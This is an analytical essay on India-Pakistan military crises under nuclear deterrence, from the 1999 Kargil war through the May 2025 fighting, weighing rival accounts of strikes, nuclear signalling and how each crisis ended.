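Pakistani officials made veiled nuclear threats during the crisis. The committee saw these as part of an effort to present Kashmir as a nuclear flashpoint and draw in outsiders. Tellis and colleagues think this view is overstated. They found that the warnings came only after India's redeployments had become large and visible to Pakistani intelligence, which suggests that Pakistan was at least partly trying to stop India from escalating along the international border. The timing supports their reading, since a government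 that only wanted publicity could have started making threats in early May.

### The dispute over Pakistan's nuclear readiness

In May 2002, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported on a forthcoming paper by Bruce Riedel, who had been President Bill Clinton's adviser on South Asia. According to Dawn's summary, Pakistan's army mobilized its nuclear arsenal in July 1999 without telling Sharif. Riedel wrote of "disturbing information" that Pakistan was preparing the arsenal. The paper made front pages in Washington and London and later became a chapter, *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2010), in a book on the war edited by Peter Lavoy. A later Dawn article, *N-missiles had been readied for launch*, made the stronger claim that the army had prepared nuclear-tipped missiles to meet a possible Indian attack.

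In his 2006 memoir, Musharraf called talk of preparing nuclear strikes preposterous and said that Pakistan could not yet deliver a nuclear weapon in 1999.

Both men had an interest in their own version, because a nuclear alert makes Clinton's diplomacy look more important and Musharraf's operation more reckless. The word "preparing" could also mean anything from moving warheads out of storage to getting missiles ready to fire. An army that expected India to attack across the border would have had good reason to move warheads, and American satellites or intercepts might have detected the movement without showing its purpose. Some precautionary movement therefore seems plausible, but the public evidence is too thin to support a claim that missiles were ready for launch.

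If Musharraf was telling the truth, he sent his troops over the Line of Control under a nuclear threat that Pakistan could not yet carry out. India could not have relied on Pakistan's inability to do so in 1999. Either way, the alleged preparations cannot explain Vajpayee's order, because he gave it more than a month earlier.

### The meeting at Blair House

By early July Sharif was looking for a way out and asked to see Clinton. They met on 4 July at Blair House, the president's guest house in Washington. That morning the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told Clinton this was the most important day of his presidency. Riedel writes in *Remembering Sandy Berger and the day he saved the world* that Berger warned that two nuclear-armed states were on an escalation ladder that could end in Armageddon, and that Clinton had one chance to persuade Sharif to withdraw.

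Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, described the talks in a memoir. In the passage that Outlook India's *Excerpts* reprinted, Clinton compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis and began to say what would follow if even one bomb were used. Sharif finished the sentence, saying it would be a catastrophe. Clinton then told him he had a press statement ready putting all the blame on Pakistan, and Sharif "went ashen".

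Sharif agreed to take "concrete and immediate steps for the restoration of the Line of Control". Talbott writes in *Back from nuclear brink* that the Americans wrote this sentence and that the text called for a ceasefire only after Pakistan's troops were back on their own side. Pakistan had planned for the ceasefire to come first, which would have left its troops where they were. In return, Clinton reaffirmed his long-planned visit to South Asia.

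The meeting's effect is debatable, because Pakistan was already losing the ridges. Indian troops retook Tiger Hill on the day of the meeting, and four days later their commanders said they held 99 percent of the Batalik–Yaldor area and 90 percent of Dras. But Pakistani troops still held some positions, and India would have had to take each from below. The agreement probably spared India some casualties, and it gave Sharif an American request to cite when he ordered the withdrawal. According to the *N-missiles* article, Riedel said that Sharif "wanted desperately" to find such cover.

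Clinton used the danger of nuclear war to argue for a Pakistani withdrawal, whereas Pakistan had hoped that danger would win it a ceasefire with its troops in place. He threatened to blame Pakistan publicly, which was effective because India had stayed on its own side of the Line of Control.

### Why India did not cross

There are three common explanations for why India didn't cross the Line of Control: it feared nuclear war, it wanted other governments on its side, or it didn't need to cross because it was winning. All three fit what happened. They differ most in what they imply India would have done if its infantry assaults had failed.

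| Explanation | What India would have done if the assaults had failed |
|---|---|
| Nuclear fear | Stayed on its own side anyway, sent more troops and guns, and in the end accepted a bad ceasefire or the loss of the heights |
| Diplomatic support | Waited for as long as other governments were pressing Pakistan to leave, and crossed only when that pressure had clearly failed |
| Success without crossing | Crossed fairly soon, probably by air first, against supply bases such as Skardu |

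The third explanation, India's success, can account for why the order lasted into July but not why Vajpayee gave it on 25 May. Malik had just told him that the situation was serious and nothing important had been recaptured. Ministers may have expected a quick success, but India lost three aircraft in three days and took no major height until 13 June. It kept to the order during those 18 days of poor results.

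Diplomacy has a similar weakness as an explanation. Tellis and colleagues report that the American response particularly surprised India, after years of American pressure over its nuclear programme, and that India learned from Kargil that foreign attention could help it. Since India was surprised by this benefit, it probably didn't hold back mainly to obtain it. Vajpayee may have hoped for some sympathy in May, but the full diplomatic value of restraint became clear only in June. From then on, it was a strong reason to keep the order not to cross, since crossing would have lost India that advantage.

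The best remaining explanation for the original decision is fear of escalation. Tipnis had been warning about it for ten days, and Lambeth writes that the government was determined to avoid a wider war. But Tipnis and Patney were worried about Pakistan's air force and a conventional war along the whole border, which would have been serious even if neither side had the bomb. India had faced the same worry in 1965 and crossed the border anyway. Nuclear weapons made a wider war more frightening in 1999, but these accounts do not show how much of the fear on 25 May was about nuclear war.

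Fear of nuclear war and the success of limited force are more closely connected than the table suggests. In the original case of the earlier calculation, the stronger side did best at level 2. If limited force had turned out not to work, and levels 1 and 2 each offered only a one-in-ten chance of success, their payoffs would fall to 9 and 0. Level 3, at 20, would then become the best choice, even though the nuclear risk at each level and the harm from a nuclear war had not changed. A government that sincerely fears nuclear war can therefore stay behind the line while limited force is working and cross it once limited force has failed.

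The preparations fit this combination better than nuclear fear alone. A government that had ruled out crossing under any circumstances would still have wanted to guard its border, but would have had less reason to mobilize on this scale or allow hot pursuit. If the assaults had kept failing into late summer, with snow about to close the passes and Pakistan still on the heights, India would more likely than not have bombed targets across the line. It would probably have started with supply bases close to Kargil, because those strikes would have been easiest to present as part of the same fight. A ground offensive across the international border would have been much less likely, since it would have come far closer to meeting Pakistan's stated conditions for nuclear use.

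Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have helped to keep Indian forces out of Pakistani territory, as Musharraf expected, but they did not protect the Pakistani soldiers on the ridges. India had enough men and guns to drive them out from its own side of the Line of Control, and they were too few and too poorly supplied to hold out until a ceasefire.

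## The four days of fighting in May 2025

Unlike at Kargil, India opened the fighting itself in May 2025, by striking targets inside Pakistan in reply to a terrorist attack.

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. Many witnesses said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. A militant group called the Resistance Front claimed responsibility and then withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, called the attack a "false flag" operation and offered to join a neutral investigation. India refused. McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and military personnel from the two countries for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*. Some of the Indian interviewees attributed the refusal to India's experience after the 2008 Mumbai attack, when it handed over evidence and, in their view,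 Pakistan did little with it. Clary notes in a Stimson Center study that India released little evidence tying Pakistan to the attack, but that most governments accepted its conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants.

On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers the two countries share. Pakistan said diverting the water would be an act of war and promised to react with "full force across the complete spectrum of national power". In *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, Kimball and Liang (2025) read that phrase as a thinly veiled nuclear threat.

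Prime Minister Narendra Modi met his military chiefs on 29 April. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff until May 2026, described the meeting in a lecture in New Delhi on 25 August 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Op Sindoor Drone Hit Pak's Kirana Hills by Accident*, he recalled that Modi let the forces choose when to act but wanted "no reason for failure" and evidence of whatever they did.

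### The strikes of 7 May and the air battle

Shortly after 1 a.m. Indian time on 7 May, India struck nine places that it called terrorist infrastructure. Five were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in the Pakistani province of Punjab. The Indian army appears to have attacked the seven closest to Indian-administered Kashmir, with guided artillery and drones. India used cruise missiles and glide bombs against the other two, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, which were deeper in Punjab and had decades-old links to the militant groups Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. It did not attack Pakistani military sites, and says it told Pakistan, over the hotline between the two armies' operations chiefs, that it would stop there if Pakistan did not escalate.

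India said the strikes killed more than 100 terrorists. Clary doubts that figure because Pakistan had two weeks to empty the buildings it expected India to hit. He thinks India was mainly warning Pakistan that no part of its territory was off limits. Pakistan's count of the dead rose from at least 26 civilians (The War Zone, 2025) to 31 people on 8 May and 40 civilians on 13 May.

Pakistan's air force had its one clear success that same night. A study by the Swiss think tank CHPM, summarized by The Week (2026), describes Pakistani fighters firing long-range missiles while at least one ground battery also engaged the Indian aircraft. The Pakistanis concentrated on India's French-built Rafales because of their symbolic value. Pakistan has claimed to have shot down five or six aircraft, while Clary finds evidence for up to four losses. The *Washington Post* located three crash sites in India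 and identified a Rafale and a Mirage 2000. A video shows an alleged fourth site, and foreign officials confirmed at least one or two losses. India at first neither confirmed nor denied any losses, saying only that all its pilots were home.

One explanation for the losses is that India had decided to spare military targets. India's naval attaché in Indonesia said that political leaders had forbidden strikes on them, so the air force could not attack Pakistan's air defences first. Chauhan, however, said in his lecture that the air force was free to defend itself and to hit anything that got in its way. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026) contrasts the two versions and also cites Chauhan as saying that the chiefs had first planned to use only artillery, drones and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle in search of a target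 and then dive into it. By his account, Modi wanted something "big", the defence minister insisted on adding Bahawalpur, and only the air force could reach it. The jets were therefore used because political leaders wanted a bigger target, and the leaders' call for restraint may have left Pakistan's defences intact.

The attaché and Chauhan may both be right, since Indian forces could have been allowed to shoot back but not to destroy radars and missile batteries in advance. Open's sympathetic article *Gen Chauhan established the credibility of Operation Sindoor* accepts that the mandate may have prevented such attacks. Attacking the batteries first would have helped a great deal if ground-based missiles hit the Indian aircraft, as one retired Indian general thinks likely, but less if the missiles came from Chinese-made fighters, as an American official told Reuters.

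On 10 May, after two days of attacks on Pakistani radars, India struck much more important targets, and there is no sign that it lost more aircraft. But The Wire, also reporting the Swiss study, says that Indian jets fired from deep inside Indian airspace that night, which would have protected them even without the attacks on radars. Sparing military targets probably made India's losses on 7 May worse, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause.

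The fighting could have ended that morning, after India had punished Pakistan and Pakistan had shot down Indian aircraft in response. Clary infers that Pakistan's leaders did not think those losses were enough to deter another attack.

### Drones and denials

India said that Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places in northern and western India that night. Pakistan's military spokesmen denied this and any other such attacks until the last night of the conflict. Videos, witnesses and debris show that Indian air defences were firing heavily. According to Indian press reports, most of the drones were crude and were used to clutter radar screens and probe for air-defence sites. Layton (2025), in a paper for the Australian air force, gives Indian figures of 300 to 400 drones for one wave and about 600 for the whole conflict.

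India answered on the morning of 8 May with loitering munitions aimed at air-defence sites. It called this a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity" and claimed to have knocked out a radar in Lahore. Pakistan acknowledged four wounded soldiers and partial damage to equipment. The following night was similar, and India claimed to have knocked out a second radar.

Pakistan denied having attacked, which made India's reply look like fresh aggression in Pakistan. The Pakistani army's chief spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who believed the Indian version might have thought that strikes on Lahore and Karachi, their two largest cities, were out of proportion to drone attacks on much smaller Indian ones. India could say that each of its strikes merely matched Pakistan's, although each radar it destroyed would make a larger attack easier.

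Meanwhile, the two armies shelled each other across the Line of Control in Kashmir, where more than 50 people died over the four days, possibly more than half of all the deaths in the conflict. Many were villagers, because both armies have long fired on villages when tension is high.

### The night of 9–10 May

The two governments disagree about who struck first on the last night. India says Pakistan attacked at least 26 places in the early hours of 10 May. Pakistan says it fired only after India had hit its air bases, according to Shah, Shahzad and colleagues, who interviewed 14 people for a Reuters reconstruction of the day. Outside chronologies are also hard to reconcile. McClafferty says India's strikes began at 1:40 a.m. Indian time, while the Indian briefing that Clary quotes puts Pakistani missile attacks on Indian bases at the same minute.

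The best evidence that Pakistan fired first is an interception near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres inside India, shortly after midnight. Indian press reports identified the target as a Fatah-II, a Pakistani short-range ballistic missile. But India would have needed hours to prepare an attack on 11 sites, so it was probably getting ready before the interception. Pakistan's spokesman had also rejected calls for de-escalation that evening, saying India "should take a hit". Both sides had probably decided to escalate before either knew what the other was about to do.

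India first struck the air bases at Nur Khan, Rafiqui, Rahim Yar Khan and Sukkur. It then struck the bases at Sargodha, Bholari and Jacobabad, a drone or command site at Murid, and radars at Chunian, Arifwala and Pasrur. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said India wanted to strike "where it would hurt".

Satellite images confirm hits on most of the bases, including craters in two runways and damage to large hangars. A Pakistani official who visited Nur Khan the next day said that two roofs were gone and that the hangar of a refuelling plane, which was in the air during the strike, was damaged. A senior Indian officer said the strike had hit a command centre there. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control analyst who studied the images, concluded that the damage would not disable the bases. According to the Swiss study, Sargodha was out of action, but an image from 11 May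 shows repairs there.

By 5 a.m. Pakistan had announced its own operation, using larger explosive drones and Fatah missiles. It claimed it had done major damage at 15 air bases and destroyed part of an S-400, India's Russian-made air-defence system. India acknowledged limited damage at four places. Clary found no image clearly showing serious damage. The Fatah warheads were large enough to leave visible marks, so he thinks most or all of the missiles missed or were shot down.

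India's claims about Pakistani aircraft are also doubtful. Its air chief said air defences had shot down five fighters and one large aircraft (Organiser, *Army Chief explains planning and execution of Op Sindoor*). The Indian air force separately estimated that about fifty long-range weapons had destroyed at least four or five F-16s, a radar plane and a transport, according to an article on the Swiss study in The Week (2026). When Clary wrote in late May 2025, there was no clear evidence that the strikes had hit any aircraft in the hangars.

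| | What the evidence supports | What remains a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Indian aircraft | Up to four lost on 7 May | Pakistan: five or six |
| Pakistani aircraft | No clearly confirmed loss by late May 2025 | India: five fighters and a large aircraft in flight, and others in the base strikes |
| Pakistani bases | Hits on most of the air bases India named, with cratered runways and damaged hangars | India: hits on three radar sites and Rafiqui as well |
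| Indian bases | Limited damage at four, by India's own account | Pakistan: major damage at 15 and to an S-400 |
| Deaths | Fewer than 200 in all, more than 50 of them near the Line of Control | India: over 100 terrorists on 7 May. Pakistan: 40 civilians |

### What neither side did

Clary takes the absence of crewed flights across the border as a sign of how seriously each side took the other's air defences. Brut's *Operation Sindoor* (2026) quotes Chauhan giving a different reason for India's choice of weapons, that keeping to drones and other low-flying weapons "would have kept the threshold of conflict low". Launching missiles from its own side of the border suited India for either reason, so the absence of crewed crossings is weak evidence of how much political restraint it was showing.

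On the ground, the armies made only small raids in Kashmir and did not exchange fire across the border south of it. McClafferty notes that India avoided mobilizing its army in a way that threatened an invasion, since that would have crossed one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines. India had mobilized on a large scale during the Kargil war.

The navies manoeuvred in the Arabian Sea but did not fight, though this might have been the next front to open. According to an Indian journalist close to the government, a Pakistani officer used the hotline on the morning of 10 May to raise fears of an attack on the port of Karachi. Chauhan said that Pakistan's daily briefings had put India's aircraft carrier 100 to 300 nautical miles from its true position. If so, Pakistan was preparing for an attack without knowing where the carrier was.

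### American alarm and the National Command Authority

On 8 May, US Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he phoned Modi. Treene reports in CNN's *Vance called Indian prime minister to encourage ceasefire talks* that "alarming intelligence" had arrived on the morning of 9 May, Washington time. Vance urged Modi to talk to Pakistan and described a way out that he thought Pakistan would accept. Modi was non-committal, according to Reuters, and warned that India would answer any Pakistani escalation more forcefully.

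Nobody has said publicly what the intelligence was. *The New York Times* linked American fears to the strike on Nur Khan, but Vance called at 9:30 p.m. Indian time, about five hours before that strike. The strike may have added to those fears but cannot have started them.

*The Wall Street Journal* offered another explanation, summarized in ThePrint's *Trump feared India could arm BrahMos with nuclear warhead to target Pakistan*. American intelligence had detected launches of the BrahMos, a fast Indian-Russian cruise missile, and believed it could carry a nuclear warhead. Officials said President Donald Trump feared India might put one on a later missile, or Pakistan might use a nuclear weapon. India says the BrahMos is purely conventional and is not controlled by its nuclear command. Debris suggests India had been using the missile since 7 May, so another launch on 9 May would probably not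 have raised new concern unless something else had changed.

Clary suggests that the Americans may instead have seen Pakistan preparing its ballistic missiles, or a change in the readiness of its nuclear arsenal. He doubts that preparations for conventional missile launches alone would have changed American policy so quickly. Changes in Pakistan's arsenal have drawn Washington into earlier crises, but his suggestion about 2025 remains a guess.

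Pakistan's most open nuclear signal came after India's main strikes. Around 7:30 a.m. local time on 10 May, Pakistan's military said Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. Three hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said no meeting had been scheduled. The foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, later said there had been no reason for alarm.

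Pakistan's announcement looks more like a message to Washington than preparation for nuclear use. Michael Kugelman, a South Asia analyst, told Reuters that it may have been an indirect call for mediation. Within about an hour, the United States said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. That timing fits Kugelman's reading, but the two men may have spoken before Pakistan's announcement, so it is unclear whether the announcement prompted the call. Asif's denial came after Pakistan had begun trying to arrange a ceasefire, when the message was no longer useful.

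Clary finds less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between the two countries. Asif told Reuters on 28 April that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if "there is a direct threat to our existence", and no Indian strike came close to posing one. A strike that Pakistan misread might have been more dangerous.

### Nur Khan and Kirana Hills

Nur Khan is in Rawalpindi, close enough to Islamabad for the explosions to wake people in the capital. It is a little over a mile from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. After naming the base at the 11 May briefing, Bharti added, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad." Chaklala is the military district that contains both the base and the headquarters.

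India clearly meant the strike to frighten Pakistan's leaders, but it is less clear that it meant to threaten their control of nuclear weapons. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that the nuclear headquarters was not a target, and one said the strike showed India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. From Pakistan's perspective, a missile that could hit the air base could also hit the headquarters and perhaps leave the country unable to retaliate. Clary thinks India was still "several doors away" from the nuclear one. But he also told Reuters that the outcome was no reason to repeat the risk, which he compared to pulling the trigger again after surviving Russian roulette.

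Kirana Hills is about 10 kilometres north of the Sargodha air base, and reports have long linked it to an underground store for nuclear weapons. Soon after the conflict, people on social media claimed that India had bombed it and caused a radiation leak. Bharti denied it, telling reporters, "We have not hit Kirana hills, whatever is there." Clary found almost nothing to support the story, and one of the circulating videos was from another conflict.

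In his August 2026 lecture, Chauhan agreed that India had not targeted the hills but said that a loitering munition had probably hit one of them. India had sent many of these munitions to look for radars around Sargodha, he said. Each could stay in the air for about two hours, and one that found no radar would eventually come down somewhere.

The Week reported that Pakistan's foreign ministry "categorically" rejected Chauhan's claims and said no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure had been compromised. The denial does not quite rule out Chauhan's version, because a small drone could hit a hillside without harming anything beneath it.

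Chauhan's account is plausible but unproven. He was explaining pictures of smoke that he said Pakistani media had shown, and did not say that India had tracked a munition to the hills. Clary had already found the origin of such footage doubtful. The Caravan goes too far in treating a strike on nuclear infrastructure as a fact, but it is right about the danger. By Chauhan's own account, India sent weapons to search for radars within 10 kilometres of a suspected nuclear store, without knowing where the weapons would fall if they found none. Pakistan could not have told a stray drone from the start of an attack on its arsenal.

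India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and some of McClafferty's interviewees said the agreement had held throughout the crisis. But it covers only the facilities each side declares, and it does not protect an air base that also has a nuclear role. A drone could also run out of fuel and crash at a sensitive site by accident.

### How the shooting stopped

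This account of the final hours is chronological and uses Indian time, which is half an hour ahead of Pakistan's. Several of the times come from Indian officials or journalists.

| Time on 10 May | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00 a.m. | Pakistan's military says the National Command Authority will meet |
| About 8:30 | Washington announces that Rubio has spoken to Munir |
| 9:15 | Pakistan's operations chief tries the hotline, and his Indian counterpart does not take the call |
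| About 10:00 | India launches its second wave of strikes |
| About 11:00 | India says it will not escalate if Pakistan does not; Asif denies that a nuclear meeting is planned |
| About 11:30 | Washington announces that Rubio has spoken to India's foreign minister |
| About noon | Pakistan's mission in Delhi repeats the request for hotline talks |
| 1:15 p.m. | The two operations chiefs speak |
| 3:30 p.m. | They agree to cease fire from 5:00 |
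| 5:25 p.m. | Trump announces the ceasefire |

Chauhan said that around 10 a.m. Pakistan had "picked up the phone and said they wanted to talk", and the air chief asked whether to go ahead with a strike on Sargodha. Chauhan told him to do it and to find two more targets. One was Skardu, the supply base that India had left alone throughout the Kargil war. Bad weather prevented that strike, so India hit Bholari instead. Chauhan also said the planners had set themselves a rule that "the last strike or the winning note will always be delivered by us".

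This is a retired general's account of his own success, given 15 months later, but its timing fits other evidence. The Swiss study puts a second wave of Indian strikes at 10 a.m., and according to the reported Indian timeline, Pakistan first tried the hotline 45 minutes earlier. If the account is accurate, India bombed a major air base after learning that Pakistan wanted to talk, and within about an hour told reporters that it was committed to non-escalation.

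Pakistan says it followed a similar rule. Its spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, said India had asked for a ceasefire earlier: "We told them we will communicate back after our retribution." Fighting can't end while both sides insist on striking last. It ended in this case partly because each government could believe, or at least say, that it had already struck hard enough. Munir seems to have agreed to seek a ceasefire before Pakistan could have known how little damage its missiles had done. According to Chauhan, Pakistan was still looking for satellite pictures of the damage on 12 May. If Pakistan had known sooner, it might have been more willing to stop, or it might have decided it needed to fire another salvo.

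### Who asked for the ceasefire

India says that Pakistan asked for the ceasefire and that the two armies arranged it without outside help. Pakistan says that India asked first, and thanks Washington for mediating. The two accounts overlap more than either government admits. India says it used the hotline on 7 May to offer to stop if Pakistan did not retaliate, and this may be the request that Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, had in mind. Accepting the offer would have meant not responding to India's strikes that night. On 10 May, however, Pakistan called India repeatedly.

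Rubio seems to have told each side that the other was ready to stop. Dar told Reuters, "Rubio said that Indians were ready to stop." An Indian official said that Rubio had passed on a Pakistani offer to stop if India did too. Both messages may have been true, since India had said since 7 May that it would only respond to attacks. Because the messages went through Washington, neither government had to ask the other directly, at least at first.

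American officials saw their job as getting the two sides to talk, and did not draft the agreement. The Wire concludes that the two operations chiefs worked out the mechanics themselves but that American pressure got them to talk by phone. This seems fair, although Washington was not the only outside influence. BBC's *How backchannels and US mediators pulled India and Pakistan back* (2025) also credits regional countries and private diplomatic channels. Kimball and Liang name China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Britain among the governments that urged a halt.

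The American announcement offered Pakistan more than India had agreed to give. Rubio said the two governments would begin talks on "a broad set of issues at a neutral site", which India denied. India also denied Trump's claim that he had used trade as an inducement. Bloomberg's *Tense Trump-Modi Call Helped Unravel Decades of US Policy* (2025) describes how Trump's repeated claims angered the Indian government and led to a tense conversation with Modi on 17 June. India has long refused to let outsiders mediate over Kashmir, so it had good reason to play down the American role.

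### Whether India could have pressed on

Clary points out that if India had a decisive advantage on 10 May, it could have kept fighting. It had damaged several air bases, Pakistan's missiles had achieved very little, and Pakistan was asking to talk. India's army chief later said that the fighting could have gone on for weeks or months. Generals often make such claims, but India could surely have continued stand-off strikes for another few nights.

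Pakistan says its counterstrikes disproved India's conventional superiority and that India asked for a ceasefire, which implies that India stopped because it had to. India's loss of several aircraft on 7 May gives this account some support. The account is harder to reconcile with the last night, when Indian strikes did visible damage and Pakistan's did almost none. The repeated calls on 10 May also suggest that Pakistan was by then more anxious to stop than India.

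Indian strikes made Munir more willing to stop, but they were not the only reason. He also had American encouragement and a counterattack he could present as a success. According to many Indian accounts and the Swiss study, air superiority forced Pakistan to ask for a ceasefire, but Munir had probably agreed to pursue one before the second wave at 10 a.m. The agreement halted military action on land, in the air and at sea. When Rubio announced it, he mentioned no Pakistani promise to act against the groups India blamed for Pahalgam, so if India was in a position to dictate terms, it did not use that position to get such a promise.

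Clary concludes that India did not think more strikes were worth prolonging a damaging and dangerous crisis. This is an inference, since no record of India's decision is public, but it fits the evidence best. India had already hit the militant sites it had chosen and shown that it could reach Pakistan's main air bases. Another night of similar strikes would have added little. To achieve much more, India would have had to attack from the sea, disable Pakistan's air force or send in its army, and each would have brought it closer to Pakistan's stated conditions for nuclear use.

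## How India's strikes on Pakistan have widened since 1999

In 1999 India would not let its aircraft cross the Line of Control, but in May 2025 it struck air bases in several provinces of Pakistan. Either the maximum force worth using rose over those 26 years, or India had been staying well below it.

India did not strike Pakistan in the two big crises that followed Kargil, which began when gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001 and Mumbai in November 2008. It struck across the Line of Control in 2016, and its strikes widened in 2019 and again in 2025.

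| Crisis | Where India struck | Targets | Means | Pakistan's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02, after the attack on parliament | Nowhere | None, though India planned attacks across the Line of Control | About 800,000 troops sent to the border | Mobilized its own army, tested missiles, banned and arrested militants |
| 2008, after Mumbai | Nowhere | None | Diplomatic pressure | Arrested some militant leaders |
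| 2016, after Uri | Just across the Line of Control | Places where militants gathered before infiltrating | Five teams of soldiers | Denied that the raids had happened |
| 2019, after Pulwama | Balakot, in Pakistan proper | What India called a militant training camp | Bombs from 12 crewed jets | Sent jets across the Line of Control the next day and captured an Indian pilot |
| 2025, after Pahalgam | Pakistan-administered Kashmir and Punjab, then bases farther afield | Militant sites, then radars and air bases | Cruise missiles, glide bombs, guided artillery and drones | Shot down Indian aircraft, then sent drones and missiles against Indian bases |

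The severity of the terrorist attacks does not explain the trend. The Mumbai attack killed 174 people, and India did not respond militarily. It did strike after attacks that killed 19 soldiers in 2016, at least 40 paramilitary police in 2019 and 26 civilians in 2025.

As its strikes reached deeper, India sent fewer people across the Line of Control to carry them out. Soldiers crossed on foot in 2016 and pilots flew over for about four minutes in 2019, but in 2025 India relied almost entirely on weapons launched from its own side.

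### Two crises without a strike

After the attack on parliament, India demanded that Pakistan hand over the leaders of two militant groups, and sent its army to the border. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, cite reports that India planned to seize territory at several points across the Line of Control, and that it prepared a large commando raid for January 2002 but called it off. (Moeed Yusuf is a former national security adviser of Pakistan.) Pakistan's army was in place first because its bases are closer to the border, while India's reserve formations took more than a month to arrive. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, writes that by then India had lost its chance to go in, do some damage and leave before Pakistan was ready.

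Tension rose again in May 2002, when gunmen killed more than 30 people at an army camp at Kaluchak in Jammu. Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days. In June the American envoy Richard Armitage persuaded Musharraf to promise to stop infiltration across the line permanently, and in October India began to withdraw its troops.

Rakesh Sood, a retired Indian diplomat, quotes an explanation from Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser at the time. Mishra was fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if India crossed the border, but thought actual use "uncertain, perhaps doubtful". He was certain, however, that there would be an all-out war. The air force chief had a similar worry during the Kargil war.

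The mobilization may have achieved more than any of India's later strikes. Pakistan banned five militant organizations in January 2002 and detained more than 800 people. According to Sood, firing and infiltration across the line had fallen by 90 percent by late June. A ceasefire in November 2003 lasted five years. India spent about $1.5 billion and suffered 798 casualties without fighting a war. But the United States deserves much of the credit, because it wanted Pakistan's army free to help in Afghanistan and pressed both sides hard. Yusuf and Zeb note that India never got the permanent end to militancy it had demanded.

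In 2008 ten gunmen held out in Mumbai for three days. India captured one of them and intercepted their calls to handlers in Pakistan, so it had much better evidence than it would release in 2025. Officials in Delhi gave Sood two explanations for why India did not strike. Some thought Pakistan's willingness to use nuclear weapons first had deterred it. Others thought India could not hit the headquarters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group responsible, without killing civilians, and did better by getting Washington to put pressure on Pakistan. If the second explanation is right, Pakistan's nuclear weapons already left room for a conventional strike in 2008, but India lacked the means to carry out a suitable one.

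### Three strikes, each deeper

The 2016 raids were modest. On the night of 28 September, five Indian teams crossed the Line of Control along a front of more than 150 kilometres and returned before dawn. India had quietly made raids like these before, but this time it announced them. It published no evidence, and Pakistan denied the raids had happened, blaming artillery fire for the deaths of two of its soldiers that night. Because it had denied the raids, Pakistan was under little pressure to retaliate.

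India's 2019 strike on Balakot was harder to deny. Balakot is in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, outside the disputed territory of Kashmir, and India announced the strike within hours. Pakistan said the bombs had fallen on an empty hillside, but it still sent aircraft across the Line of Control the next day. In the fight that followed, an Indian pilot ejected and landed on the Pakistani side. India threatened to fire missiles to get him back, according to *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026). On 28 February, Pakistan promised to release him, and it did so the following evening.

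By 2025 Pakistan could no longer deny India's strikes. Modi had told his commanders to bring back evidence, India released video of the strikes at once, and Pakistan immediately admitted casualties. An article in War on the Rocks argues that this gave Pakistan "irresistible incentives to hit back", and harder than after Balakot. Indian leaders wanted proof to show the public at home, but releasing it removed the ambiguity that had let Pakistan do nothing in 2016.

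India's ambitions had also grown. At a meeting on 29 April 2025, participants chose a military response and concluded that it had to be "unthinkable", according to Chauhan's lecture as reported in The Pioneer's *Modi told forces to ‘teach Pakistan a big lesson’ after Pahalgam attack* (2026). Another raid like Balakot would hardly have met that standard.

Striking across the Line of Control also carried less diplomatic risk than before. At Kargil, India won support abroad by staying on its own side. In 2016, Sood notes, neither the United States nor other Western governments criticized India for crossing.

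### Cold Start, Nasr and full-spectrum deterrence

Because India's mobilization in 2001–02 was slow, Indian planners looked for a quicker way to attack. The best-known idea was Cold Start, in which brigade-sized formations would cross the border at short notice and advance only a short distance. The plan was meant to inflict a defeat on Pakistan too small to justify using nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether India ever adopted the plan. Sood reports that Indian officials said it had not, while the former Pakistani ambassador Akram (2026), in *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia*, treats the plan as established doctrine.

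Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 70 kilometres, and a policy it calls full-spectrum deterrence, under which it keeps nuclear weapons for both the battlefield and distant targets and may use them against a conventional attack. It would be hard to believe that Pakistan would destroy Delhi over a few kilometres of Punjab, but somewhat easier to believe that it would use a small warhead on the Indian tanks that had taken them, even though it might be firing at its own soil. India says it recognizes no difference between battlefield and strategic nuclear weapons, so Pakistan could not count on the exchange staying small.

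Sood thinks talk of Cold Start gave Pakistan a perfect justification for building such weapons. If so, India got very little from the idea. It made no ground attack, and it now faces missiles meant to make a ground attack more dangerous.

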